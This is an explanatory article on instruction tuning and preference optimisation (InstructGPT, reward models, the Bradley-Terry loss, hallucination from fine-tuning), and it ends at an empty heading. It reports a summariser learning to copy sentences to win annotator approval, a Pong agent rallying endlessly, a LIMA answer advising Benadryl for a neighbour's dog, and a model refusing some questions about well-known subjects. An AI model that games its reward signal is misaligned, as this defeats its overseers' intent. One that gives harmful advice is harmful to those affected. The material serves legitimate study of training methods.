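# Instruction tuning followed by preference optimisation as the training recipe for assistant models

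## Why a text predictor has to be trained into an assistant

Instruction tuning followed by preference optimisation turns a language model that continues text into an assistant that answers requests. First the model learns to imitate good answers that people have written. Then people compare answers from the model, and further training moves it towards the kind they prefer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the version that most later work starts from in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. OpenAI, where they worked, named the models InstructGPT and later trained ChatGPT in much the same way.

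Instruction tuning and preference optimisation are forms of post-training, which follows pretraining, a model's first and usually largest round of training. Pretraining produces a base model, and the case for the method depends on how a base model responds to requests.

### What a base model does

A base model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole:

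$$\rho(x_0 \cdots x_{n-1}) = \prod_{k=0}^{n-1} \rho(x_k \mid x_0 \cdots x_{k-1})$$

Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the logarithm of this probability over a huge amount of existing text. To generate text, a program draws one token from the model's probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. GPT-3, the base model for InstructGPT, has 175 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports training it on 300 billion tokens, about 60 per cent from a filtered crawl of the web and the rest from a second web collection, books and Wikipedia.

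A text predictor continues a prompt as if it were the opening of a document. A request therefore produces the sort of text that tends to follow such a sentence, which may or may not be an answer. Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 and an InstructGPT model of the same size, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more writing assignments, about a child curious about the games of the gods, a young man's adventure in a distant era, and a schoolchild with an imaginary friend. InstructGPT began the story, with the frog lost, exhausted and in need of a time machine. GPT-3's output is still a reasonable prediction, because an instruction to write a short story plausibly appears on the web in lists of exercises at least as often as it appears above a finished story.

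The researchers chose that prompt to make the point, but they did not select among the outputs, and they note that GPT-3 can manage such tasks with more careful prompting. On another of their prompts, a question about a piece of code, GPT-3 printed four multiple-choice options instead of an answer, although it does answer that question about half the time. So the base model often has the ability but does not use it reliably. Size alone does not make it reliable either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has more than twice GPT-3's parameters, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and calendar trivia.

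Ouyang and colleagues call the next-token objective misaligned because it differs from the objective of following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Two years earlier, Brown and colleagues had noted that their objective weighted every token equally, regardless of importance. They also suspected that a useful assistant has to take actions towards a goal, whereas a base model only makes predictions. They listed learning the objective from humans as one way forward.

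In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) described three problems with training a model to maximise the likelihood of human-written text. The training objective does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing the wrong synonym. It also pushes the model to put probability on all the writing in the dataset, including the bad writing. Finally, quality can drop when the model continues its own output, which may not resemble its training data. These problems apply to imitating hand-written answers as well as web text, which is why preference optimisation follows instruction tuning.

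### Prompting, fine-tuning and rewards

The simplest remedy is to prompt the model with a few solved cases before the request, so that the most likely continuation is another solved case. This doesn't change the model itself. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 examples, which raised GPT-3's accuracy on a set of trivia questions from 64.3 per cent with no examples to 71.2 per cent.

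In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic extended the idea to a whole assistant. They placed 14 invented conversations, 4,600 words in all, before whatever the user typed. This made base models behave like assistants, and the models often avoided harmful behaviour even though none of the conversations contained a refusal. The larger models lost little or nothing on other tasks. But the researchers doubted that prompts could achieve much more, because a prompt makes a model imitate some text. A model imitating an honest and capable helper may imply that it can book a flight when it cannot.

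Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters by continuing its training on a smaller dataset chosen for a purpose. Around 2020, it usually required thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each task and had to be repeated for each new one.

Two further terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that improves behaviour by trial and error. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and a reward is a numerical score for what happened. Lambert uses the example of a thermostat, where the policy is the rule for switching on the heater based on the room's temperature, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A language model is already a policy, where the prompt is the situation and the response is the action. It usually receives a single reward for the complete response.

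KL divergence measures how far one model's output probabilities differ from another's. For a policy $\pi$, a second model $\rho$ and a prompt $x$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}\right]$$

This quantity is the average, over responses $y$ drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for $y$ to the other model's. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and large when the policy gives high probability to responses to which the other model gives almost none.

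### Learning a reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning first succeeded on tasks where someone could write down the reward, such as the score in a video game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addressed tasks where nobody can. For example, it is hard to define a properly scrambled egg in terms of a robot's sensor readings. Having a person grade everything the robot does is impractical, because these systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Demonstrating the task doesn't help either if the robot's body is nothing like a human's.

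In their solution, a person watches two clips of one or two seconds each and picks the better one. They chose comparisons over numerical scores because people's comparisons were far more consistent. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the policy trains on the reward model's scores while people continue to compare new clips. People judge less than one per cent of what the system does.

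With 700 comparisons, simulated robots came close to the performance they reached when trained on the true reward. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons and had more mixed results. On Qbert, the system trained on human choices never learned to beat the first level. Perhaps the better argument for the method is that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from 900 comparisons in under an hour, since it is unclear how anyone would write a reward function for that. When the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model could capture only part of the goal, which the policy then maximised. In Pong, the player sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score, and rallied endlessly.

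Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to language, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. Annotators chose the best of four continuations of a book passage, judging cheerfulness in one experiment and vivid description in another. The policy could already produce competent text before this training, but optimising for reward without restraint would make its output incoherent. The researchers therefore subtracted from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence from the original model. The penalty keeps the text coherent and varied, and keeps the policy's outputs within the range where the reward model's scores are meaningful. For style, 5,000 comparisons were plenty.

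After training on 60,000 comparisons of summaries, however, the model mostly copied, taking whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 per cent of the time on news articles. Annotators preferred its summaries of the Reddit posts to human-written ones 96 per cent of the time, which worried the researchers. The researchers had told annotators to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying. A copied sentence is usually accurate, and an annotator in a hurry can check it at a glance, so the training rewarded copying even though the researchers did not want it.

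Stiennon and colleagues, who included several members of the earlier team, tried to improve the quality of the judgements. They collected comparisons in large batches between training runs, because poor annotation had been hard to catch in time when comparisons arrived continuously. They also trained the annotators, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept measuring agreement. By the end, annotators agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73 per cent). The earlier team's figure was 46 per cent on Reddit summaries, but its annotators chose among four options, so guessing would give 25 per cent agreement rather than 50.

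"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" describes nearly every step of the later recipe. The researchers fine-tuned a model on human-written summaries of Reddit posts, collected about 65,000 comparisons, fitted a reward model, and then optimised the fine-tuned model against it with a KL penalty. The resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained for only this one task, but annotators preferred its summaries to those of an imitation-trained model ten times its size.

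### Instruction tuning on existing datasets

A separate line of research widened the range of training tasks without using human comparisons. Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google introduced the term "instruction tuning" in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021). They took 62 public datasets for tasks such as translation, sentiment classification and question answering, and wrote ten templates for each that phrased the task as a plain instruction. They then fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter base model on the mixture and called the result FLAN.

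Wei and colleagues tested whether FLAN would follow instructions for tasks outside its training. They sorted the datasets into twelve clusters by type of task and left the whole cluster being tested out of training, which is stricter than leaving out a single dataset. With no examples in the prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. The instructions themselves mattered, since fine-tuning on the same data without them did substantially worse. But instruction tuning did little for tasks that already look like text prediction, such as finishing a sentence, and it made models of 8 billion parameters and below worse at unfamiliar tasks. The researchers guess that learning the training tasks used up the smaller models' capacity.

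A month later, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) reported much the same result in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, with a smaller model and more varied prompt wording. Through an open call, 36 contributors helped build a collection that reached 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets. The team trained T0, an 11-billion-parameter model, on part of it. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets at about a sixteenth of the size.

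FLAN and T0 show that following instructions is a skill that carries over from one task to another. However, their data came from research benchmarks, which tend to use tasks that a program can score. Ouyang and colleagues found that classification and question answering made up only about 18 per cent of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent. An open-ended request, such as one for a story about a frog, has no single correct answer for a program to check against.

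### The aim, and the recipe in outline

When a request has no single correct answer, training an assistant requires some standard for a good one. Askell and colleagues proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant attempts the task concisely, asks for missing details, and redirects ill-informed requests, such as one to build a website in assembly language. An honest assistant is accurate, including about what it can and cannot do, and calibrated, so that claims it makes with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. A harmless assistant avoids giving offence and declines to help with dangerous acts, though Askell and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as harm varies with people, cultures and circumstances.

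The three aims conflict when a user wants help with something harmful. Ouyang and colleagues, who adopted these aims, had annotators prioritise helpfulness to the user in the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. They also measured truthfulness instead of honesty because honesty depends on what a model believes, which they could not determine.

Askell and colleagues also gave a reason to expect that training on comparisons would add to what imitation achieves. Models trained to rank answers picked out the better one far more accurately than models trained to imitate when the answers varied by degree in quality, as summaries do. Ranking brought almost no gain when answers were simply right or wrong, such as code that passes or fails its tests. Most requests to an assistant have answers that vary by degree. However, these experiments tested whether models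 could recognise good answers, and the evidence that this would help models write them came mainly from the earlier work with summaries.

InstructGPT applies the summarisation procedure to the whole range of requests that people send to a language model. It has three steps, for which OpenAI hired about 40 annotators:

1. Annotators write demonstrations, each a good response to a prompt, and the base model learns to imitate them through supervised fine-tuning.
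2. The model produces several responses to each of many prompts, annotators rank them from best to worst, and a reward model learns to predict the rankings.
3. The fine-tuned model, now treated as a policy, generates responses to new prompts, and reinforcement learning raises their reward scores while a KL penalty holds the policy near its starting point.

When annotators compared the results, they preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

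## Learning from answers written by people

Supervised fine-tuning needs prompts that resemble real requests and a good answer to each. At the start of the InstructGPT project, OpenAI lacked even the prompts. Its customers used GPT-3 through an API, an interface for using the model from other software, and seldom wrote their prompts as instructions, presumably because GPT-3 was poor at following them.

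### Prompts, writers and demonstrations

Ouyang and colleagues therefore asked their annotators to write three kinds of prompts. For plain prompts, annotators wrote any tasks they could think of, as long as the tasks varied. A few-shot prompt was an instruction with several solved examples, such as a request to give the sentiment of a tweet followed by tweets marked positive or negative. The third kind fit the uses that people had described when they applied for access to the API.

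OpenAI trained a first model on this material and released it in early 2021. Customers could try it in the Playground, a web page for typing prompts to a model, where a notice warned them that OpenAI might train on what they typed. Most prompts collected after that came from the Playground. The researchers dropped prompts that shared a long opening with another, kept at most about 200 from any one customer, and removed training prompts that contained personal information. They also separated training data from test data by customer, so that later tests would use prompts from customers whose prompts the model had never seen.

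The demonstrations still came mostly from the earlier period. The training set had 11,295 prompts written by annotators and 1,430 from customers. The larger number overstates the variety, because the researchers turned each few-shot instruction into many examples. For example, five labelled tweets yield five examples, each with one tweet as the question and the other four as context. This also helps explain why the annotators' prompts were long and their answers short. Their demonstrations averaged 38 tokens, and half had 18 or fewer, while demonstrations for customer prompts averaged 88. These averages imply about 550,000 tokens of demonstrations in all, roughly the length of a few novels. GPT-3 had trained on 300 billion tokens.

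OpenAI found its annotators through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs, and the researchers measured how often these judgements matched their own. The researchers also graded candidates' written answers to delicate prompts out of 7. Candidates then said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge text, which partly made up for OpenAI being legally unable to hire by demographic group. The researchers aimed for 75 per cent agreement and a writing grade of 6, but made the final choice subjectively.

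Of the nineteen annotators who answered a survey about themselves, about three quarters were under 35 and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22 per cent each, followed by American at 17 per cent. The annotators were told to work out what the person who wrote a prompt wanted, and to skip the prompt if that was very unclear.

### From a conversation to a weight update

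A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, so modern assistant models use a chat template to convert each conversation into one before training. As Lambert explains, the template gives every message a role. The system role holds background instructions from the developer, such as today's date or an order to talk like a pirate. The user role holds what the person types, and the assistant role holds the model's responses. A typical template writes each message as a special opening token, the name of the role, the text, and a special closing token.

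During training, the sequence ends with the demonstration and its closing token, so the model learns to produce that token when an answer is complete. When someone uses the model, the template ends the sequence where an assistant message begins. The model is still predicting text, but the most likely continuation of this transcript is the assistant's answer. The program stops generating when the closing token appears.

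Templates differ between model families, and a small mismatch can spoil training. Templates have also become more elaborate as models have learned to reason at length and use tools. Lambert's *Lecture 2* describes OpenAI's newer Harmony format, which puts the model's reasoning, tool calls and final answer in separate channels.

The training objective is the one from pretraining, except that it usually covers only the response. For a prompt $x$ and a demonstration $y$ of $T$ tokens, the loss is

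$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1 \cdots y_{t-1})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$. The model reads the prompt as context but gets no training in predicting it, since its job is to answer users and not to imitate them. Developers call this masking the prompt, and Meta did it for the chat models it described in *Llama 2* (2023). In a conversation with several turns, a developer can count either all the assistant's messages or only the last one.

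Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France, and the demonstration consists of three tokens: "Paris", a full stop and the closing token. The model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5. After "Paris" it gives the full stop only 0.2, because it gives a higher probability to a comma, which would lead to more text. After the full stop it gives the closing token 0.8. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.61 and 0.22, so the mean loss is about 0.84.

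The training program then calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, and adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. The model scores every possible next token, then converts the scores into probabilities. The upward push on the correct token's score is 1 minus its probability. Here the pushes are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, so the full stop, which had the lowest probability, gets the strongest push. If later updates raised the three probabilities to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.85, the mean loss would fall to 0.53.

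In practice, each update averages over a batch of demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues used batches of 32 for their two smaller models and 8 for the largest. Lambert puts typical learning rates, which set the size of each update, at a tenth to a hundredth of those in pretraining.

### Sixteen passes through the data

Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 epochs, or full passes through the training data, which is roughly 6,400 updates for the smaller models. After the first epoch, the loss on held-out demonstrations started to rise. That is the usual sign of overfitting, where a model learns the particulars of its training examples and does worse on new ones, and the usual response is to stop training.

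The researchers kept training because human ratings and scores from the reward model, which the second step of the recipe produces, both rose with further epochs. They chose which saved version of the model to keep by its reward score, because that predicted human preferences better than the held-out loss did. The reward model learns from people's rankings, so the imitation stage of InstructGPT depended on those rankings too.

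This is probably because the held-out loss measures how much probability the model gives to one annotator's exact words. A model that puts most of its probability on one good phrasing leaves little for another person's. If the probability of an annotator's token drops from 0.1 to 0.01, the loss on that token rises by 2.3, even when the model's most likely token is just as good.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, saw the same pattern with a different base model and different data. As training went on, their model got worse at predicting 2,000 held-out answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, while ChatGPT gave its responses higher grades. They chose among versions from the fifth to the tenth epoch by hand, using 50 prompts.

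Some imitation stages are shorter. Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models for two epochs at this stage. OpenAI's annotators compared InstructGPT with models trained for 16 epochs, but OpenAI started reinforcement learning from separate models trained for two epochs on the demonstrations, with 10 per cent pretraining text mixed in.

### How many demonstrations are enough

Meta started with public instruction data but found that many of the datasets lacked diversity and quality, especially for dialogue. It replaced millions of third-party examples with a much smaller number from its own annotators, who wrote both the prompt and the answer. Results improved notably, and Meta stopped collecting at 27,540 examples. Models trained on data from different annotation companies differed markedly in quality, so the data needed careful selection even when paid annotators wrote it.

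Meta's researchers also compared the human-written answers in 180 examples with samples from the fine-tuned model, and found that the samples were often competitive. This was a small check by people with a stake in the model, and *Llama 2* does not report how often the samples were competitive. But the result led Meta to shift its annotation spending from writing demonstrations towards comparing responses, because another demonstration adds little once a model writes about as well as the people who wrote its training answers.

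Zhou and colleagues used far fewer examples, fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 of them with no preference comparisons or reinforcement learning. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, the instruction site wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from a research dataset. The prompts were varied, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. To get this style from Stack Exchange, they kept only top answers with a score of at least 10 and discarded any that were too short, too long or in the first person.

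Crowd workers then compared the model, LIMA, with five others on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's 43 per cent of the time. Against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, the figure was 65 per cent. LIMA and DaVinci003 had different base models as well as different training methods, so this result can't isolate the effect of the training method or show that imitation can replace preference optimisation.

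Further experiments on a 7-billion-parameter model suggest that the quality and variety of training examples matter more than their number. Filtering Stack Exchange answers for quality raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale. Training on varied questions from Stack Exchange gave better results than training on uniform how-to questions from wikiHow, although the two sites differ in other ways too. Increasing the amount of data up to sixteenfold brought no improvement. In another test, adding 30 conversations to LIMA's 1,000 examples raised the share of excellent turns in live chats from 45 to 76 per cent.

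However, the number of examples understates the size of LIMA's dataset. Its 1,000 answers contain about 685,000 tokens, more than all of InstructGPT's demonstrations combined. LIMA used fewer prompts, but its answers were much longer and more carefully chosen. Zhou and colleagues also concede that such examples take a lot of mental effort to write and that LIMA is less robust than commercial products.

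They used these results to argue for what they call the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model gains almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which formats to use with users. If so, a rather small set of examples should be enough for the later training.

Lambert, in the November 2026 text of the RLHF book, thinks the hypothesis has some of the right intuitions but for the wrong reasons. A few thousand examples can change a model a lot and raise its scores on tests of chat quality, but those gains do not always carry over to harder skills. Base models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems learn to write out long chains of reasoning and then score higher on a range of reasoning tests, which Lambert does not consider a superficial change. Developers are also spending a quickly growing share of their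 computing power on post-training, which would be odd if it only set the format.

Much of this dispute is about whether post-training creates an ability or draws out one that the base model already had. Lambert grants that base models have a great deal of latent ability, and accepts that lighter post-training recipes draw it out. LIMA's results are good evidence that a strong base model needs few examples to become a decent conversationalist. They are much weaker evidence about mathematics or long programming tasks, because the test consisted largely of everyday questions and writing requests and barely covered either.

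Developers have moved towards using more data. Lambert suggests around a million prompts as a base for later training. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about 300 million tokens of instruction data, and Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens of reasoning data a year later. Other models now write most of the answers, though Lambert notes that developers still need human writers for unfamiliar kinds of work, such as tasks in healthcare and law.

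### The limits of imitation

A model trained to imitate people's writing learns from the bad as well as the good, as Stiennon and colleagues had warned. In one of LIMA's test prompts, someone wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's dog to keep it quiet. The model replied, much like a forum post, that it had used Benadryl on dogs before, and gave advice on using it. Better writers would help, but the model would still be learning to match them. People can often recognise a better answer than they could write, but demonstrations can't convey that judgement.

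Demonstrations also contain no bad answers. In the Paris example, the update that raises the full stop's score lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability. It lowers the comma's score in the same way whether the remark about the Seine that would follow is true or false. Lambert points out that instruction tuning trains the model token by token towards one particular response, whereas training on human feedback uses judgements of whole responses and shows the model which kinds to avoid.

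### Demonstrations of unfamiliar facts

Annotators also cannot see what a base model has learned. When an annotator writes a confident, correct answer about an obscure town, the model is trained to give that answer even if it has no information about the town. Researchers had long suspected that this teaches models to hallucinate, or produce fluent but false statements.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They asked the base model each factual question many times, using ten different prompts, each with its own set of solved examples, and classed a fact as unknown if the correct answer never appeared. They then fine-tuned the model on question-and-answer sets of the same size but with different shares of unknown facts.

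The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 epochs, it had learned few of them and they did almost no harm. After 50 epochs it had learned them all, and it had become worse at questions it could previously answer. With training data made up entirely of unknown facts, accuracy on the best-known facts fell from 95.6 per cent at the early stopping point to 55.8 per cent. Across all the runs, the relationship was close to a straight line:

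$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown facts the model has learned, each as a share of the whole dataset, and accuracy is a percentage. Learning unknown facts therefore lowered accuracy about as much as learning known facts raised it.

One remedy was to replace the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". On a dataset where half the facts were unknown, a model trained this way answered 59 per cent of questions at the early stopping point and got 61.8 per cent of those right. Longer training no longer reduced this accuracy. The model made far fewer false claims, but it also withheld some correct answers, and the share of all questions it got right fell from 43.0 to about 36 per cent.

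The slow learning of new facts supports the superficial alignment hypothesis's claim that knowledge comes from pretraining. But training on facts the model recalled only sometimes gave better overall accuracy (43.6 per cent) than training on facts it always recalled (40.5 per cent). The format was identical in both cases, so fine-tuning must have changed how well the model used its knowledge, not just its style.

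The experiment used one model and short answers, but Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. Accuracy on facts outside the training data fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned new facts, but held steady when the training data contained only facts the model had already learned. With 15,000 examples of ordinary instruction data, accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak. Penalising drift from an early snapshot of the model cut both drops to about 2 points.

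The two teams explain the damage differently. Gekhman and colleagues found that teaching a model unknown facts about the locations of places also worsened its answers about founders, and concluded that the model was probably learning a habit of answering without grounds. Kaplan and colleagues trained models on invented facts and varied the names. Facts about realistic names damaged existing knowledge, and the damage grew with the number of facts, but even a million facts about random strings of characters caused almost no damage. They attribute the damage to interference between similar entries in the model's memory, because a general habit of guessing should not depend on what the names look like.

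Kaplan and colleagues' result is good evidence about why models forget, but they count an error as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. Their result therefore doesn't show what happens with questions the model could never answer. For those, *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) reports that a model's answers tend to resemble the responses attached to unfamiliar examples in its training data. If those responses are confident assertions, the model's answers will be too. Each explanation could be right for a different kind of error.

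Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, studied the problem using 3,468 demonstrations written by volunteers. They split each answer into claims and quizzed a 4-billion-parameter base model on each one. The model failed to recall about a fifth of the claims that depended on knowledge, so the researchers rewrote the answers to leave those out. When the model was fine-tuned on the rewritten answers, 56 per cent of the claims in its biographies of real people were supported by Wikipedia, compared with 36 per cent when it was fine-tuned on the originals.

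The gain came largely from the model writing less. It declined to write 252 of the 500 biographies, up from 4, and the total number of supported claims fell by half. Most of the new refusals concerned people about whom the ordinary model had fabricated claims, but on a second test the model also refused to answer some questions about well-known subjects.

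## Ranking responses and fitting a reward model

People can recognise better answers than they could write, so comparisons can keep improving a model after it outperforms the people who wrote its demonstrations. Comparing answers also takes less work than writing them. Many of Meta's researchers preferred demonstrations when they began work on the Llama 2 chat models, but changed their minds for these reasons. They also argued that people differ less when they compare answers than when they write them.

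There is some evidence that models can outperform human writers. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, hired professional writers to write the assistant's side of conversations. Crowd workers preferred the responses of Anthropic's trained model to the writers' about 57 per cent of the time. The researchers advise caution because the test may not represent real tasks and the model had been trained on the preferences of Anthropic's crowd workers.

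### The ranking task

For InstructGPT, an annotator received a prompt with between four and nine responses, mostly from models that had been through supervised fine-tuning only. The annotator first read the responses one at a time, gave each an overall rating from 1 to 7, and answered yes-or-no questions about specific faults, such as whether the response failed to follow the instruction, made something up, gave harmful advice or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. The annotator then ranked all the responses from best to worst. OpenAI encouraged ties between responses of similar quality and dropped the tied pairs before training. It trained the reward model on the rankings alone and used the ratings and fault labels to evaluate finished models.

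Stiennon and colleagues had shown annotators two summaries at a time. Ranking a longer list yields more comparisons for the same amount of reading, because $K$ responses contain $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four responses give six pairs and nine give 36. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings for 33,207 training prompts, or about 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs before ties were removed. Customers wrote 26,584 of these prompts and annotators wrote 6,623. Annotators had written most of the demonstration prompts, so the rankings carry much more information than the demonstrations about what OpenAI's customers wanted help with.

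### From an order to a score

A ranking gives the order of the responses, but reinforcement learning needs a number for each one. The usual bridge is a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each item has a positive strength $p$, and that the probability of someone preferring item $i$ to item $j$ is $i$'s share of their combined strength:

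$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

A neural network can output any number, including a negative one, so Lambert substitutes $p_i = e^{r_i}$, where $r_i$ is the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ then gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any score gap into a probability. A gap of zero gives an even chance, and a gap of 2 gives an 88 per cent chance that the higher-scored response is preferred.

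Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. As in supervised fine-tuning, the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. If $y_w$ is the response that the annotator preferred and $y_l$ the one that lost, the loss for a ranking of $K$ responses to the prompt $x$ is the average over its pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(y_w,\, y_l)} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)$$

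The network that computes $r_\theta$ is a language model with its last layer replaced. The original layer turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token, while the new one turns the state at the end of the response into a single number.

Suppose an annotator ranks four responses A, B, C and D from best to worst, and the reward model currently scores them 1.5, 0.7, 0.9 and −0.6. The ranking contains six pairs:

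| Preferred over | Score gap | Predicted preference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.8 | 69% | 0.37 |
| A over C | 0.6 | 65% | 0.44 |
| A over D | 2.1 | 89% | 0.12 |
| B over C | −0.2 | 45% | 0.80 |
| B over D | 1.3 | 79% | 0.24 |
| C over D | 1.5 | 82% | 0.20 |

The mean loss is 0.36, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives every response the same score. More than a third of the total loss comes from B and C, which the model ranks in the wrong order. Training widens the gap between the scores in each pair with a strength of 1 minus the predicted probability. This is 0.55 for B and C but only 0.11 for A and D, so a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly changes the model.

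The Bradley-Terry model makes the strong assumption that people's preference odds multiply. If they prefer A to B by two to one, and B to C by two to one, the model implies that they prefer A to C by four to one. Real preferences need not follow this rule. They can even be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, which no set of scores can represent. A score gap also doesn't show whether everyone in a group wavers or the group is split into two firm camps. Lambert describes the model as a useful approximation that worked in early research and remained in use.

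### Batches, the zero point and model size

A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, each response could contribute to up to eight separate updates, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data. They then kept all the pairs from a prompt together in one update. The model now had to process each response only once, so nine evaluations covered all 36 pairs, and it was much more accurate on held-out comparisons. Averaging the loss over each prompt's pairs also stops a prompt with nine responses from counting six times as much as a prompt with four.

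More than one pass through the data still led to overfitting, and a single pass became standard practice. This may not be a firm rule, since Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, trained reward models from many combinations of base model and data, and eight of the best eighteen were trained for two passes.

The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change it. Reinforcement learning, however, uses each score on its own as the reward, which makes an arbitrary overall level awkward. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the scores so that the annotators' demonstrations averaged zero. A positive score then means that a response scored higher than the average demonstration. This sets the overall level, but the loss includes no comparisons between responses to different prompts, so a score of 1 need not mean the same for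 a poem as for a translation.

OpenAI used one reward model with 6 billion parameters to train policies of every size, including the one with 175 billion. Reward models with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons, but their training was less stable. This made them a poor starting point for the value function, a second network that the reinforcement learning algorithm needs. They would also have greatly increased the compute needed for reinforcement learning. The 6-billion-parameter models trained reliably at a wide range of learning rates and led to equally strong policies. This may mean that judging is easier than writing for language models too, although the researchers describe these results as preliminary.

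### How well people and reward models agree

The annotators who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another on 72.6 per cent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50 per cent. OpenAI hired a second group from the same companies who took no screening test and produced none of the training data. They agreed with one another 77.3 per cent of the time, so agreement does not seem to have depended on the screening.

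Ouyang and colleagues tested whether a reward model learns the habits of particular annotators. They divided the training annotators into five groups, trained reward models on the rankings from four groups and tested them on the fifth, repeating this for each group. The models predicted the choices of annotators whose rankings they were trained on 72.4 per cent of the time and those of new annotators 69.6 per cent of the time, so most of what they had learned carried over to new people.

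The reward models may have had room to improve on 72.4 per cent accuracy, even though the annotators agreed with each other only 72.6 per cent of the time. A model that always predicted the majority's choice would match an individual annotator at least as often as another annotator does, because annotators are sometimes in the minority. If every comparison divided the annotators in the same proportion, 72.6 per cent agreement would mean a split of about 84 to 16, and this model would be right about 84 per cent of the time. If the annotators were unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split on the rest, it could not do better than 72.6 per cent. The true ceiling is somewhere between these figures.

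Anthropic's data suggests that reward models average out some of the noise in individual judgements. Bai and colleagues found that their researchers agreed with the crowd workers only about 63 per cent of the time. On the same sample of about 320 comparisons, the largest reward model matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the crowd workers did, even though it was trained on crowd workers' choices.

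### Whose preferences the model learns

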